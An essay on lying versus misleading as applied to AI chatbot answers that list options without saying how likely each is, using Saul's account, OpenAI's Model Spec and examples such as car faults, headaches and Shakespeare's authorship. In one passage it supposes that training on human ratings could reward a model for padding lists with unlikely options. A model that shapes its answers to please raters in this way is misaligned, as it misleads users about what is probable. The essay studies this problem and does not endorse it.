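In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, Jennifer Saul (2021) roughly defines lying as saying something you know is false in order to deceive. Deliberately misleading someone means saying something true in order to give them a false belief. Saul would be lying if she said, "I'm an expert on statistics." She could create the same false impression by saying, truthfully, "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel." Likewise, a mechanic who is 92% sure the battery is the problem, but names three parts in the hope of selling a longer inspection, misleads the owner without lying.

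Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is no better than lying if everything else is equal, and that except in very special contexts, a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. Many people think the mechanic has done something less bad than lying, but the owner pays for the same needless inspection in both cases.

In one of Saul's examples, someone wants a person with a fatal peanut allergy to eat a meal containing peanut oil. It hardly seems to matter whether the would-be murderer lies or misleads with a true statement. Sam Berstler, who thinks lying is generally worse, replies that the moral difference is real but small, and that the attempted murder far outweighs it. If so, we should look for the difference in small deceptions like the mechanic's.

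*Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts Saul's case with that of Seana Shiffrin, whom it presents as holding that lying is distinctively wrong. One consideration in Shiffrin's favor is that misleading leaves some trust intact. An owner who discovers that a garage pads its lists can still believe that each part it names might be faulty, but couldn't rely even on that after catching the garage lying.

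An option list loses most of its usefulness, though, if the owner can trust only the literal claim that each cause is possible.

*Better lie* argues that misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits a greater trust. A liar needs us only to accept what they assert, while a misleader also needs us to work out what they imply. This counts against another defense people give for misleading, that the listener jumped to the conclusion and so shares the blame. The owner who assumes that the mechanic had a reason to mention the fuel pump is doing what a good listener should.

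Philosophers still dispute the traditional view that misleading is preferable to lying. Huete Rodríguez (2023), in *You shall not lie nor mislead (unless it is a need)*, reviewed the main positions, sided with those who see no grounds for that preference, and rejected a recent argument for it by the philosopher Herzog.

Both of Saul's definitions require an intention to deceive, which a language model may not have. Its training could still lead it to produce misleading lists. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings rewards confident fluency, because raters like comprehensive, polished answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. The paper is about models that invent facts, but raters' preference for comprehensive answers could also reward a model for adding unlikely causes to a list. Similarly, the forum post *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly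 Useful Than One Might Initially Think* observes that people tend to pick the truths that make them look good.

If nobody intends the false impression, the developer's fault is closer to negligence. A company that knows users take padded lists at face value, and could easily fix the wording, isn't excused by the fact that every option was possible.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version tells them not to mislead people, either by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the ..." (OpenAI, 2025). The lopsided model's 92% would change the owner's understanding a lot, but withholding it would again count as misleading only if the model did so deliberately.

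OpenAI also lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways a model might steer users towards an agenda of its own. That description fits a deliberately slanted list better than one that leaves out options through carelessness.

The advice on uncertainty doesn't depend on intention. A model should express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly when a mistake could have serious consequences. The bare list of car parts doesn't meet this standard, because the owner would act differently on 92% than on 36%.

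OpenAI prefers that its models express confidence in everyday language. Unless someone asks for numbers, the model should avoid percentages and use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" when it has a leading guess, and "I'm not sure" when it has none. It should also avoid unnecessary hedging, so if someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should just say yes.

None of these passages covers which options to name or what order to put them in. OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A list with one right option and two wrong ones has no obvious place in that ranking. If a list counts as a hedged right answer whenever it includes the right option, a model can do better by adding more options.

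One of the examples comes closer to a rule. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York, answer, and invite them to say if they meant a different Rochester. It answers for the most likely meaning and briefly mentions the alternative.

OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* says an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On October 29, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and that OpenAI dropped much of the detailed style guidance. Advice as specific as avoiding percentages is therefore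 more likely to have changed than the ban on misleading people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

We know less about whether models follow the advice. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec, an average of fewer than three prompts per point. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model they tested, complied 87% of the time. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the responses. Since a language model did poorly at telling faithful lists from unfaithful ones in the SelfReflect tests, an automated grader might well miss a flattened list unless its instructions mentioned the problem.

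### A dangerous but unlikely diagnosis

OpenAI's rule of thumb about uncertainty suggests that a model should add a few words to a list if a common reading of it would lead the user to act differently than they would if they knew the model's probabilities. Those words should rule out that reading or, in Grice's terms, cancel the implicature.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache might read, "It could be tension, a migraine or a bleed in the brain." A better reply would be, "It's almost certainly a tension headache. I don't expect a bleed, but I mention it because it is dangerous. If the pain reached its worst within a minute or so, you should go to an emergency department now."

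The first sentence gives a rough probability, and the second gives the naming rule. As in the earlier doctor example, a patient who knows the bleed was mentioned because it is dangerous can give it a much lower probability. Knowing the reason also makes the patient less likely to mistake "almost certainly" for tact. The last sentence is useful even if the model's probabilities are wrong, because the patient can check it.

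Leaving out the bleed would not be honest, even though it would avoid frightening people. OpenAI rules out white lies told to make someone feel better, and leaving out a fatal possibility could do more harm than most white lies.

### A contested question

If a user asks who wrote Shakespeare's plays, answering "Shakespeare, Christopher Marlowe or the Earl of Oxford" makes a fringe theory look respectable. Adding more candidates makes this worse. If the list also included Francis Bacon and the Earl of Derby, a reader who thought all five were equally likely would put an 80% chance on someone other than Shakespeare.

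OpenAI asks models to give each view attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support" and to present each view's strongest arguments. These requests can conflict. If a view deserves 3% of the attention in a 200-word answer, it gets six words, which is too few for its strongest argument. The model needs to state the balance of support outright instead of conveying it through the space each view gets: "Nearly all scholars think Shakespeare wrote the plays. A few people have argued for Marlowe or the Earl of Oxford, and I'll explain why, but the evidence for either is weak."

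Questions of value are different, because there may be no fact to assign probabilities to. OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives each side a paragraph. That seems fair, but a reader could conclude that economists or voters are evenly divided. The model could add, "I've given both sides equal space to set out the arguments, but that doesn't reflect how many people hold each view."

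### A request for ideas

If a user asks what to cook for six friends and the model suggests "chilli, lasagne or a vegetable curry", there is no single correct answer for the list to mislead them about. The model may have been far more likely to suggest chilli than curry, but the user doesn't need to know that. Requiring lists to match the model's answer distribution would do harm here, because people who want ideas often want unusual ones.

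The user could still take the first dish as a recommendation. If it isn't one, adding "in no particular order" is enough to prevent the misunderstanding. If there is a reason to prefer one dish, the model can give it: "Any of these would work, but the chilli is easiest to make the day before."

Clarifying questions are similar. When a user asks for the Giants' roster, OpenAI approves of a reply that asks whether they mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Japanese baseball team. The three are probably not equally likely, but the user already knows which team they mean, so the list can't mislead them about that.

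The wording of a request doesn't settle which kind of list the user needs. A car owner who says "Give me some ideas about why my car won't start" is looking for the actual cause, even though the request sounds like brainstorming, and may spend money testing the ideas.

### Objections to the duty

Some wordings leave much less room for error than others, though none gives everyone the right impression, because readers interpret lists in different ways. An owner who takes "almost certainly the battery" to mean only 80% is 12 points below the lopsided model's figure, while one who divides a bare list equally is 59 points below it. For the balanced model, "these are about equally likely" would correct an owner who would otherwise have put the battery at 80%. The duty requires developers to prevent large errors that they can foresee, which they can do without knowing how each reader thinks.

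Another complaint is that probabilities make answers longer. For a short list they needn't, as a word count shows.

| Reply | Words, counting each percentage as one |
|---|---|
| It could be the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump. | 12 |
| Almost certainly the battery; less likely, the starter motor or fuel pump. | 12 |
| Battery (92%), starter motor (5%) or fuel pump (3%). | 9 |

An AI has a duty to say how likely its claims are only where the probabilities would change what the user does. Qualifying every claim in a long answer with dozens of uncertain ones would bury the advice, but in most long answers, at most a few claims need it.

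The hardest objection is that a model may not have access to its own distribution, as the results from Zeng and colleagues suggest. If such a model starts labeling an option "most likely", it may replace a vague but true statement with a false one. Someone who thinks only false statements count against a speaker would then prefer the bare list. On Saul's view, the bare list gets no credit for merely avoiding a false statement, and readers will still infer something from it.

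Part of the reply is that the owner needs to know how likely each fault is, not how likely the model is to give each answer, and developers can check the model's estimates of the former against repair records. Until they have, the model can say, "Any of these could be the cause, and I can't tell you reliably which is likelier. The battery is the quickest to test, so I'd start there." This tells the owner that the order isn't a ranking by likelihood and explains why the battery comes first. But a model with good grounds for its 92% shouldn't say this, because its claim that it can't tell which cause is likelier would be false as well as misleading.
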